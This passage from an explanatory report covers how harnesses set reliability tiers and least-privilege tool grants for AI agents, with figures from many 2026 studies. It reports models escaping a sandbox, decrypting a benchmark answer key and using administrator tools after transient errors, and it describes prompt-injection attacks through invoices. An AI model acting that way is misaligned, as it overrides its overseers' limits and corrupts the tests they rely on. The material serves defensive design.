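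Suppose a company gave these agents a single tier based on their average success rate across equal numbers of both jobs, which is 52%. If the company required 50% for unsupervised work, the agents would qualify for both jobs, including the one they fail three times in four. If it required 60%, they would qualify for neither, and people would have to supervise monitoring that the agents mostly do well. A separate tier for each type of task avoids both mistakes.

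A 25% success rate doesn't always rule out unsupervised work. An agent can write code unsupervised in a sandbox if good tests reject the bad versions before anyone uses them. Agents succeed more often at monitoring, but a missed warning may waste an expensive training run. The tier should record how often the model succeeds at the task, and the decision about autonomy should also consider whether anyone would notice a failure in time.

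### The arithmetic of long tasks

An agent that makes many tool calls has many chances to go wrong. If every call must succeed, each succeeds with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then a task of *n* calls succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per call | 4 calls | 10 calls | 50 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 89% | 74% | 22% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% |

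Rearranging the formula shows that a model can make at most ln *q* / ln *p* unsupervised calls if it is to finish a task with probability at least *q*. With *q* at 90%, a model that succeeds on 99% of calls can make 10 before a person should check its work, and one that succeeds on 99.9% can make 105. Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many calls.

Companies have limited their agents in roughly this way. ExxonMobil limited the sub-agents in its data-repair system to reasoning chains of three or four steps because language models were less reliable over longer ones. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 68% of agents in production ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Longer unsupervised work has since become more common. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour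 research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

Errors are rarely independent, however, and *Humanity's First Exam* shows how far off the formula can be. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 95.6% of single tries. If its tries were independent, sixteen in a row would all succeed 49% of the time, but its actual score was 80.5%. Its errors were concentrated on certain questions, which it tended to get wrong repeatedly, so fewer families of question variants contained any error. But its failures across the four variants of a question were close to independent. Multiplying its consistency on single questions across the four variants predicts 77.4%, only slightly below the actual score.

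Errors in tool calls can also be concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose a model makes no errors on half its tasks and succeeds on 98% of calls in the other half. Its average is 99% per call, but it completes 68% of 50-call tasks rather than the 61% the formula predicts. When errors are concentrated like this, trying again doesn't help much. Allowing GPT-6.2 Astra four attempts at each question raised its success rate only from 97.8% to 97.9%. A harness that retries failed calls may therefore gain little, and testing a new invoice checker ten times on one invoice reveals less than testing it on ten different invoices.

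A second model may not catch the errors either. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. If the invoice checker and the model reviewing its work both misread the same kind of table, multiplying their error rates will make the pair look much safer than it is.

Also, some errors don't ruin the task. Ritchie and colleagues tested agents in a simulated online shop whose database spelled the brand "Vortex Labs" as one word. Several models searched for the name as two words, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the brand's cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same empty result, treated it as a possible error and searched another way. An agent that recovers like this can finish a long task despite several failed calls. But when an agent misses an error, its later calls build on it. The formula already counts that task as failed, so it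 doesn't distinguish one wrong note from twenty wrong emails.

A model's rate of ordinary mistakes doesn't predict how often it will fail under attack, because attackers look for the inputs on which it fails. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on about 0.1% of single attempts, but 5% to 6% of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. A company therefore shouldn't use a tier based on ordinary mistakes to decide how far to trust an agent that reads strangers' email.

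### Why a stronger model may need tighter limits

So far, ability has been a reason to give a model more freedom. Weak models make more mistakes, so they get shorter tasks and closer supervision. There is also a good argument for giving stronger models less freedom, because they can do more damage when they fail.

The two kinds of model fail differently. In Ritchie and colleagues' shop, the older Nova 1 Pro needed to find customers in the gold loyalty tier and entered "gold" as a customer ID. GPT-5 made a subtler mistake. A customer asking about graphics cards identified herself by writing that the name on her account should be Sarah Kim, and the model took this as an instruction to change the name. That call would be properly formed and within the agent's permissions. These results date from late 2025 and newer models may avoid both mistakes, but a routine check on a call's format can still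 catch only the first kind.

Anthropic finds a similar pattern in its own models. Less capable models tend to misread a situation and make obvious errors, while more capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to block. It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. One model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

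Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the probability of a failure and the damage it could do, which the company calls the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have reduced the probability, but the possible damage has grown as agents have gained ability and access. In April 2026 the company judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too large and did not ship the model. It expects broader release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders strengthen critical systems.

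A more reliable model can still be riskier if its failures can do more damage. Suppose a weak model fails on one task in 100 and can do at most $1,000 of damage, while a strong one fails on one task in 1,000 and can do up to $100,000. If every failure does the maximum damage, the average loss is $10 a task for the weak model and $100 for the strong one. The strong model can do the extra damage only if it has something to exploit. Even an excellent model could do little damage as an invoice checker with two read-only tools and no network connection, but adding a command line could change that.

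Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, make tighter limits a general rule, though for a different decision. Their scheme governs who may obtain an AI system, from students to vetted organisations. It scores a system on capability *C*, autonomy *A*, the consequences of its field of use *D*, and its declared use and demonstrated safety *S*. Each score indicates a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

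*T* = max { *T*_C(*C*), *T*_A(*A*), *T*_D(*D*), *T*_S(*S*) }.

Access narrows as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and widens as the system demonstrates safety.

Taking the maximum would suit spawn requests. A model of modest ability with access to the payroll would land in a high tier, because its low ability couldn't offset that access. Toh and Jain also say that a declared purpose can't lower the tier that capability requires, so a parent's assurance that the child is only checking invoices wouldn't earn the child more freedom. Too many roles might end up at the top, though, because the highest of the five autonomy levels includes any system that can create sub-agents, which Claude Code's children can do by default. MAIAM is an untested proposal, and nobody has tried its tiers on roles created at runtime.

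The two arguments seem to conflict only if one limit has to cover both supervision and reach. ExxonMobil's ceiling rises with ability because it limits how much an agent may do before somebody checks. The blast radius is what the agent could affect if it ignored its instructions. A harness can use the same tier to set a separate limit for each. A strong model might work for hours without interruption inside a tightly closed sandbox, while a weak one works in short stretches with code checking the format of every call. Anthropic lets Claude Code run without approvals inside a suitably confined environment, which supports part of this approach.

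### What a tier should attach to

It is therefore unsafe to assign a tier based on a model's name alone. If a model earned its tier by summarizing text in one harness, that is little evidence of how it would handle payments in another. Hsu and colleagues assign tiers to deployments, each identified by the model and its version, the harness and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner and the time. The results on consistency and research tasks suggest adding the reasoning effort and the type of task.

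A change to the combination also needs to trigger a new decision. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate lapses if the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment change, though renewal can be quick if the change is minor. Hsu and colleagues similarly void an agent's profile when a new model or harness could alter the behaviour testers examined.

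Taken literally, these rules would leave every spawned role without a tier, because its prompt and tools are new. No outside body could certify an invoice checker that exists for an hour. Hsu and colleagues come closest to an answer. They describe a separate profile for the platform on which people build agents, which sets a software-enforced maximum level of autonomy for every agent on it. They wrote this for companies such as the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents, but the idea fits roles written by a model just as well. The harness could give a new role the tier of the nearest task type that somebody has tested, keep it below the platform's maximum, and adjust it later based on the role's own record. This arrangement depends on how well a tier carries over from one task to a similar one, which is still an open question.

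The harness also has to identify which model is running. In Claude Code, the parent can override the model named in a role's file, so a lookup based on the file could return the wrong tier. Providers also substitute models. Before Kelly and colleagues began their main tests, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers left the older model out of their results. An agent's owner who missed the announcement might have kept relying on evidence about the retired model.

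Some harnesses may also switch to a backup model when the first is unavailable or too expensive. If a harness switched an agent from Gemini 4 Carbon to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite without notice, the agent's expected consistency on easy questions would drop from 80.5% to 18.6%, while its permissions stayed the same. Switching to a stronger model is also a problem, because the sandbox may have been adequate only for the weaker one.

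A harness should therefore compare the model identifier in each response with the one its tier was set for, and hold further tool calls if they differ. This check fails if the provider changes the model without changing its name, so the operator should request a fixed version where the provider offers one. If an agent must keep working through an outage, the harness can apply limits that suit every model on its fallback list, with enough supervision for the weakest and enough confinement for the strongest.

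## Working out the smallest set of tools for a role

After setting how long the invoice checker may work before someone reviews it, the harness has to decide which tools the checker can use. The accounts assistant's draft lists some, but a hostile email may have influenced that draft, and even an uncompromised assistant may request tools the checker doesn't need. It is safer for the system to work out the list from the task itself.

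### Levels of narrowing

A grant can limit how an agent uses each tool, as well as which tools it has. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that governs more than 20 agents working on the networks of hundreds of data centres. For each call, the system checks whether the agent may use that service, perform that operation and pass those values in the current circumstances. An agent might be allowed to read a device's details but not change its configuration, or to act only during an active incident and on at most ten devices.

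Malik and colleagues report that most refusals over eight months came from the rules about values. An agent with unrestricted permission to query devices could map the entire network without calling a forbidden operation. The paper also reports no unauthorized writes, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the agents can't write to network devices or core platform services.

For the invoice checker, the levels might look like this:

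| Level | Loose grant | Narrow grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Everything the accounts assistant has | Read an invoice, look up an order |
| Resource | The shared mailbox and the whole database | The folder of March invoices and the purchase orders |
| Argument | Any database query | One order number per call |
| Data returned | The full order record | Items, quantities and prices, without bank details |
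| Duration | Until someone revokes it | One hour and at most 300 lookups |

Data that a tool returns enters the model's context and can be sent out in a later call, so it helps to trim both what the agent sends and what the tool returns. *ToolMinimize* (2026) presents software that sits between agent and tool and rewrites calls to remove personal data the tool doesn't need. It is also easy to neglect how long permissions last, because a system can authorize every call correctly and still leave an agent with permissions it stopped needing long ago. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore treats correct authorization and timely removal of permissions as separate properties.

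### Ceiling, task and prohibited combinations

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a way to fill in the tool list automatically. A role receives a permission only if its ceiling allows it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule prohibits it alongside the others. If *C*(*r*) is the ceiling of role *r* and *P*(*x*) is the set of permissions predicted for task *x*, then

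grant = *F*(*C*(*r*) ∩ *P*(*x*)),

where *F* removes permissions until no prohibited combination remains.

A fixed table sets the ceiling for each department. In the fictional company that Noyan uses, an engineering agent may read the database and a legal agent may not, because no legal work there requires it. Agents that belong to no department get their own ceilings, attached to a service account. This suits roles created at runtime, since a new role still falls under an existing ceiling. But the ceiling is the same for every task, so an engineering agent that summarizes a document could hold the same tools as one repairing a live system.

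The classifier, a separate model, narrows this down by using the task description and the department to give each of 15 permissions a confidence score. Risky permissions, such as reading the database or sending external email, need a higher score than harmless ones, such as reading the internal wiki. The agent has no input into the prediction, because a compromised agent would invent reasons to have every permission.

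An attacker who can influence the task description can still mislead the classifier, but at worst the role gets every tool its ceiling allows, minus the prohibited combinations. The risk is greater for a spawned role because its parent writes the description. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses this for coding agents by predicting the grant before any repository text or tool output is available. The predicted grant then becomes the ceiling for the whole task, and sub-agents can receive only authority within it.

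The third source exists because permissions that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. An agent that can read the order database can't leak it without a way to send data out. An agent that reads strangers' invoices may follow instructions hidden in them, but it has no private data to leak. An agent that only sends email has no private data either, and it reads nothing written by strangers. If one agent does all three, a supplier's invoice can contain an instruction to look up what the supplier's competitors charge and email the figures to a given address. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel the "lethal trifecta".

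Removing any one of the three breaks the attack. Under the fictional company's policy, an agent that can read the database can't also send external email or make web requests. If an agent would otherwise get both permissions, the filter removes the outgoing one. A web request counts as outgoing even when the agent only wants to read a page, because the address it requests can carry data. But many companies have programs that read a database and then notify another internal system over the web, and Noyan acknowledges that the rule would block this ordinary work if it couldn't tell internal addresses from public ones.

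Noyan has not yet trained the classifier, so nobody has tested the three sources together. The training data already exists. A language model that was not given the list of permissions first wrote 600 requests that employees in six departments might make. In separate calls, a model then labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed.

In the first version, 46 requests needed something above their department's ceiling. Most were for plausible work, so Noyan widened the ceilings in three ways, for example by letting Finance use the issue tracker. Noyan also clarified the policy in two places, sending lawyers' requests for personal data through the analytics department instead of giving lawyers access to the database. Violations fell to three. The exercise is more useful for finding ordinary work that the policy's author forgot than for showing that the ceilings improved. The drop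 alone can't show that, since a ceiling that allowed everything would have no violations.

To check the labels, one expert independently labelled 60 of the requests, which involved 688 yes-or-no decisions. Most permissions are unnecessary for most tasks, so two labellers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.917 at first and 0.967 after the expert had reviewed the disagreements. The reviewed figures put the rate of unnecessary grants (overshoot) at 0.2% and the rate of missing ones (undershoot) at 4.4%. The labels for a whole request were exactly right 85% of the time, so about one request in seven would get a wrong set of tools, usually one that was too small. The same person made the labels and judged the disagreements, which probably flatters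 the result.

### The invoice checker's grant

Suppose the manager asks for a comparison of March's invoices with the orders, "so that we can take any differences up with the suppliers". The company's ceiling for roles that the accounts assistant creates excludes payments. The scores and thresholds below are invented.

| Permission | In the ceiling? | Score | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
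| Read uploaded files | Yes | 0.98 | 0.30 | Granted |
| Read the order database | Yes | 0.96 | 0.90 | Granted |
| Send external email | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 | Removed, because the role can read the database |
| Read the mailbox | Yes | 0.40 | 0.60 | Denied |
| Write to the issue tracker | Yes | 0.05 | 0.60 | Denied |
| Make payments | No | – | – | Denied |

The classifier made an error about email because of the mention of suppliers, and the combination rule corrected it. Two permissions remain, but "read the order database" still covers every record in it. The three-source design doesn't supply limits on resources, arguments, data or duration, so the harness has to apply those from the earlier table.

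The checker now has access to private data and untrusted text but no outgoing channel of its own. However, it reports to the accounts assistant, which can send email and make payments. If the report is free text, a hostile instruction in an invoice can reach the assistant through it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions spread over several agents may combine in this way, and treats such combinations as something to analyse before deployment. Limiting the checker's report to order numbers, quantities and amounts would remove most of this risk.

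### Computing permissions from a plan

A classifier predicts the permissions a task needs from the task's wording. If the agent first writes a plan listing its intended calls, software can compute the permissions from that plan instead. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with OAuth, the standard that lets a user give an app access to an account without sharing the password. Each OAuth permission, or scope, covers a published list of methods, and many methods fall under several scopes, including 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar.

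Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can therefore give too much. Suppose a plan has two calls. Scope A permits the first call and three other methods, scope B permits the second and four others, and scope C permits both calls and five others. The narrowest scope for each call gives A and B, which together permit nine methods if they don't overlap, while C alone permits seven. MiniScope solves the choice as an integer program:

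minimize Σᵥ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, subject to Σ *x*ᵥ ≥ 1 over the scopes that permit call *i*, for every call *i*.

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the system grants scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(*v*) is the number of methods the scope permits.

On synthetic requests for ten real applications, the solver and its checks increased running time by 1% to 6%. When language models chose the scopes instead, they granted up to 2.19 times as many methods on average. Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough.

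The resulting set of permissions is minimal for the plan but may not be minimal for the task. MiniScope treats the agent that writes the plan as untrusted, and an agent influenced by an attacker can add a call to delete email. The solver will then include the deletion permission, and only the user can stop it from being granted. Zhu and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work.

There may also be no single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, counts one grant as smaller than another only if the other permits all the same operations and more. Two grants can each be enough for a task, and impossible to reduce without making them insufficient, while neither is smaller than the other. Xu generated tasks from tables published by Microsoft and Google, and found this in about 30% to 33% of those on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft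 365, and 3.2% of those built from Google's resource groupings, though real workloads may differ.

Two scopes would each let an agent read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The BigQuery scope permits 286 methods, including 144 that change something. The cloud platform's read-only scope permits 565, but only 61 of them change something. A solver that counts methods, as MiniScope's does, would pick the BigQuery scope, although a company worried about damage might well prefer the read-only one. A vendor's risk ratings may not settle such cases either. Google publishes none, and Microsoft gives its highest rating to two permissions for managing OAuth grants, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11.

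Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. When a harness creates a role within seconds, nobody may be available to review them, so the operator has to choose a rule beforehand, such as preferring the grant that can change the fewest things.

### Learning from past use

In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) tried to learn the tool list from experience. OpenClaw gives every session at least 15 tools, but an agent asked to summarize a document used only one, which they describe as 15-fold overprovision. Their skill economy ratio, the number of tools used divided by the number exposed, is 1/15 in this case.

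Their system, AgentWarden (Aethelgard in some versions), sorts the user's first message into one of six task types. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and reward, then chooses which of 17 tools to expose. The reward was

*R* = *U* − 0.3 · (1 − SER) − 5 · *B*,

where *U* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, SER is the skill economy ratio, and *B* counts the calls that a separate safety check blocked.

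In a comparison on 100 tasks, uncontrolled sessions exposed 13.0 tools on average. Handwritten rules for each task type cut this to 5.8, and the learned policy cut it to 4.5, so the rules achieved most of the reduction. Agents used about one tool in every case. In production testing, both saved versions of the policy exposed only a memory-search tool, whatever the task. The ratio of tools used to tools exposed encourages this collapse, because it reaches its maximum of 1 when an agent has one tool and uses it. The training simulator also had agents use a fixed fraction of whatever tools they were given, so the policy learned little about what any task required. AgentWarden now detects the collapse and goes back to the handwritten rules.

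AgentWarden barely helped on AgentDojo, where the attack success rate fell from 90.3% to 88.9% and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in the text that tools return, while AgentWarden governs tool calls. That can't be the whole explanation, because an AgentDojo attack succeeds only if the agent then makes a tool call to carry it out. More likely, the attackers could get what they wanted with the tools that AgentWarden had left available. Shortening the list is of little use if the dangerous tools stay on it, and the skill economy ratio misses this difference because it counts a spare file reader the same as a spare payment tool.

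### Granting tools as the work proceeds

Fixing the tool list at the start requires predicting what the whole job will need. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skilder, a system that lets an agent collect roles as it works. The agent begins with four administrative tools and a catalogue of roles, such as first-line support or billing. When it "learns" a role, it receives that role's instructions and tools. Skilder blocks any call to a tool outside the learned roles, and an authorization scope fixed at the start of the session limits which roles the agent can learn.

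The experimenters ran 13 scenarios on six models. In one, a user who had received ordinary support demanded that some accounts be deleted, claiming a manager had approved it verbally. When the models could see every tool, they made a destructive administrative call in 23 of 60 runs. Under Skilder they made none, because the session's scope excluded the administrator role. Specialist agents did equally well once the experimenters removed the administrator from the team. The protection therefore came from the scope, which acts as a ceiling, and gradual disclosure added little.

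Disclosing tools on demand gives agents flexibility. When a billing conversation turned into a fraud investigation, agents under Skilder learned the second role and passed 53 of 60 runs, against 55 with all tools visible. Some weaker models struggled with the extra procedure and never reached the tools they needed. Stettler and colleagues work for the company that makes Skilder, and they tested a simulated authorization layer, not the live product. Their design also lets tools accumulate, so an agent that learns a role for reading customers' mail and later one for sending mail keeps the tools for both. A check for prohibited combinations would therefore have to run each time an agent learns a role.

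Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, go further and recompute the list of available tools before every step. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, needs a description of each tool that states what must be true before its use, what becomes true afterwards, how risky it is, and which facts authorize it. Software searches for a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, and exposes only the next one. A risky tool also stays hidden until its authorizing facts hold. For example, if a user asks for a reply to a colleague's email, the sending tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. The tool never appears if the user asks for a summary instead.

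Iyer and Babu tested their method on 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools. The agent could see 26 risky tools at each step when every tool was exposed, and an average of 0.18 with their method. They also tested attacks on a mock agent that obeys any injected instruction whose tool it can see. The attacks always succeeded when all tools were visible, succeeded 25% of the time when the software selected tools by need alone, and never succeeded when tools also required authorization. The last two rates were the same with seven language models. The 25% reflects the test's design, because 20 of the 80 attacked tasks contained a risky shortcut. Iyer and Babu haven't yet tried the method on anyone else's benchmark.

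The zero success rate for attacks depends on where the authorizing facts come from. When the attacker's text could mark the recipient as confirmed, the rate returned to 25%. The method also doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after proper authorization, such as sending the wrong file to a confirmed recipient.

### Hiding a tool and blocking it

AgentWarden writes a file listing the few tools the session supposedly has, and OpenClaw copies it into the agent's prompt. This hides the other tools from the model. AgentWarden also puts those tools on a deny list, so OpenClaw won't run them.

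Hiding a tool from a model doesn't by itself stop the model from calling it. The model can guess the tool's name, remember it from training or read it in an attacker's message, and the call runs if the harness looks the name up among all its installed tools. Malik and colleagues found that agents at Microsoft regularly tried to call tools outside their scope, even though they couldn't see undeclared tools. This contradicts Sidik and Rokach's claim that "an agent cannot misuse a tool it does not know exists". Iyer and Babu's results assume a harness that refuses every tool outside the visible list.

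A block on an action has to cover every way of producing the same effect. While connecting AgentWarden to another agent framework, Sidik and Rokach found that the framework's local shell ran commands without passing through AgentWarden's checks. A shell can also do the work of most other tools, so blocking file deletion achieves very little if the agent still has an unrestricted shell. The strongest safeguard is to keep credentials away from the agent. MiniScope gives the agent a temporary session token and attaches the user's real credentials only after a call has passed its check.

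Hiding unneeded tools is still worthwhile because it saves context and prevents accidental misuse. In Iyer and Babu's test, showing all 100 tools took about 22 times as much text as showing only the selected ones. Blocking tools by name isn't enough either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but by default don't check whether each call is authorized. Amazon Web Services lists relying on the agent's own judgment, with no independent check at the tool, as a common mistake.

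### When the grant is too small

A grant that is too narrow stops legitimate work, and people who are refused repeatedly tend to ask for full access. The Microsoft system's false denial rate was 0.3%, which seems tolerable. A poor setting can produce much worse results, as Iyer and Babu show. Their software adds a penalty of 4λ to a path for each high-risk tool on it, and the operator sets λ. With λ at 0.5, the software chose short paths through tools that it then did not expose, and half the tasks that properly needed a risky tool failed. None of those tasks failed with λ at 2.

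Some work needs tools that can't be predicted in advance. An engineer's agent may start with a fault report, then need to read the code, and then to run it. Noyan's classifier receives only the first request, so it must either grant too little or give complex tasks nearly everything the ceiling allows.

When an agent requests another permission, the harness should therefore apply the same rules again to the old permissions and the new one together. Suppose the invoice checker finds an order whose price a supplier changed by email. Reading the mailbox is within its ceiling, so the harness could grant access to that one message for a few minutes. The combination rule still forbids the checker from sending external email, however good the reason. A request to make a payment exceeds the ceiling, so the harness should refuse it and record it as a possible sign of attack.

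MiniScope recalculates in a similar way. It keeps the existing permissions, finds the smallest addition that covers the new plan, and asks the user to refuse it or allow it once, for the session, or always. In one example, an email about a film night contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, and the user sees a request for full mailbox access when the task should only have required a reply. Because existing permissions stay fixed, the grant can only grow during a session. Recalculating the whole set would let the harness drop permissions the agent no longer needs.

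People can't answer every such request carefully. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. The Microsoft system offers an alternative that doesn't change the agent's grant. When an agent finds a problem, it passes the repair to a playbook, a fixed procedure that engineers have written and tested. The playbook has the permission to make the change. In the accounts office, a playbook could send suppliers a standard query filled in with the checker's order numbers and amounts.

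An operator can run Noyan's design in observe-only mode to find out how often a new set of limits would block the agent's calls. The agent can still do everything its ceiling allows, and the harness logs each call that the stricter rules would have refused. Those rules give no protection in this mode, so it is a poor choice for a role that reads strangers' invoices unless the ceiling already excludes the dangerous combinations.

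## Whether models limit privileges on their own

The methods for narrowing a grant all need components outside the model, such as a table of ceilings or a trained classifier. An operator could do without many of these if the accounts assistant requested only what the invoice checker needs, and if the checker always chose the least powerful tool that would do the job. Several research groups tested whether models behave this way in 2026, mostly with honest users and no attacker.

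### What a manager model grants its children

*CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well one model manages others. The manager works through 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering, with 258 rounds of questions. It can read only text and can open only some of the files directly, so it has to create child agents to examine the rest. For each child, it writes the instructions and chooses the model, the tools and the files the child may open. New or corrected files arrive before 44 of the rounds, and some directories are irrelevant decoys.

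Twelve models took the manager's part. The children always ran on the same small set of Gemma models, so any difference in results comes from the manager. Two of the measures concern the size of the grant, and each is an average over all the children a manager created:

tool precision = types of tool the child used / types of tool it received

path precision = files the child opened / files it was allowed to open

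Eleven of the managers had tool precision between 67% and 80%, so their children left between a fifth and a third of their tools unused. Their path precision was lower, from 36.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49.2% for Claude Fable 5. The twelfth, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 22% for tools and 12% for paths. Wide grants didn't produce more correct answers, and expensive managers weren't much more precise than cheap ones. A full run cost about $93 with Claude Fable 5 and $1.70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had a path precision of 46.3%.

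Xiong and colleagues also calculate an overall score. They multiply the share of rounds completed by the mean of four management measures, which are the two precisions, the share of children that respected a read-only job's limits on tools, and the share whose model suited the pictures or recordings they had to examine. For Claude Fable 5 this gives

0.744 × (0.764 + 0.988 + 0.492 + 0.979) / 4 = 0.744 × 0.806 ≈ 0.60.

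This score is a poor basis for deciding which model may set grants, because path precision has little weight in it. If Claude Fable 5 had allowed its child agents so many files that its path precision fell to zero, it would still have scored 51% and ranked third of the twelve models.

The precision measures are too harsh because they count every unused grant as excess, and a manager can't always foresee what a child will need. Suppose the invoice checker is given 20 files to search for one order and finds it in the fifth. Its path precision is 25%, although a smaller grant might have left out the right file. A child that needlessly opens all 20 files would score 100%. The results therefore don't prove that half of the files were unnecessary.

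Precision also doesn't show when a grant is too small. The harness blocked and counted attempts to open files outside a child's grant. GPT-5.5's children made an average of 0.48 such attempts each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's made 5.78, about twelve times as many, although the two managers had nearly the same path precision. Some managers may have sent children to look for material outside their grants.

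### Writing the permissions in advance

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measures missing permissions as well as unnecessary ones. In each of 120 command-line tasks, a model receives the instruction and the state of the computer, then lists the files an agent should be able to read, write or execute. People reviewed the reference lists of correct permissions, and code tests whether the task can be completed under the model's list and whether an attack succeeds under it.

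Leading models often withheld access to a file the task required while granting access to a sensitive file it didn't need. An operator can't fix this by telling the model to be stricter or more generous, since either change makes one of the errors worse. More reasoning time didn't help either, because it made each model more consistent in its own mistake, with some reliably granting too much access and others too little.

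Models did better when they decided on privileges in two steps, first simulating the task to list everything it might touch, then questioning each entry on the list. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that had tended to grant too little, and attacks succeeded less often with every model. A harness could handle spawn requests the same way, with one model call to draft the grant and another to trim it. The second call should not include the emails the parent agent has read.

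Training can also make a manager grant fewer privileges. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a task in which a manager had to decide, from satellite images, survey data and a legal document, whether a reported boundary change was justified. Before training, the model gave each of three child agents a whole directory and three tools for reading and searching. The trained model gave the image analyst two images and their metadata file, gave the legal analyst a single document, and let both read but not search. Tool precision rose from 60.0% to 100% and path precision from 63.3% to 100%, and the task still succeeded. This single case doesn't show how often a trained manager will grant privileges this narrowly.

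### Choosing among tools that would all work

A well-chosen grant can still contain tools of unequal power. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested which ones agents choose. Each of their 544 scenarios offers six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three are ordinary tools, and the other three have more authority than the task needs, such as an administrator's override. If *p*(*t*) is the privilege of tool *t*, and *U* is the set of sufficient tools that the agent hasn't yet ruled out, then choosing *t* is over-privileged when

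*p*(*t*′) < *p*(*t*) for some *t*′ in *U*.

The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a brief service outage, and the second works. The powerful tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns, and the main measure is the share of scenarios in which it uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In one scenario, a user asked Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. When the enrolment service was briefly unreachable, the agent's next step was to force the entry through with an administrator's tool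 that skipped the usual rules.

These agents' instructions allowed them to retry a failed tool or try another, and didn't mention privilege. The powerful tools also never failed, and the agents faced no penalty for using them. The results therefore describe what models do by default. *FORTIS* (2026) also tests defaults, giving ten models ordinary documentation with no privilege labels. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, describe the over-privilege *FORTIS* found as substantial.

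### Instructions and labels

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent what the operator wants. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of help on eight models, using the same 544 scenarios. One was an instruction to use the fewest permissions necessary and, after an error, to retry or try an equally limited tool before a more privileged one. The other was a label on each tool giving its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10, for example "administer, cost 9/10". As a control, the study replaced the labels with typical response times. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, were as follows:

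| Added text | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Instruction and labels | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved early use of powerful tools but barely changed how often the agent ended up using one. In a scenario about publishing an article, the agent without labels or the instruction tried one ordinary tool, received an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, received an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it called the first tool again and succeeded. The second run counts as a success under Yang and colleagues' measure because the agent had tried every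 ordinary tool, although a retry would still have worked.

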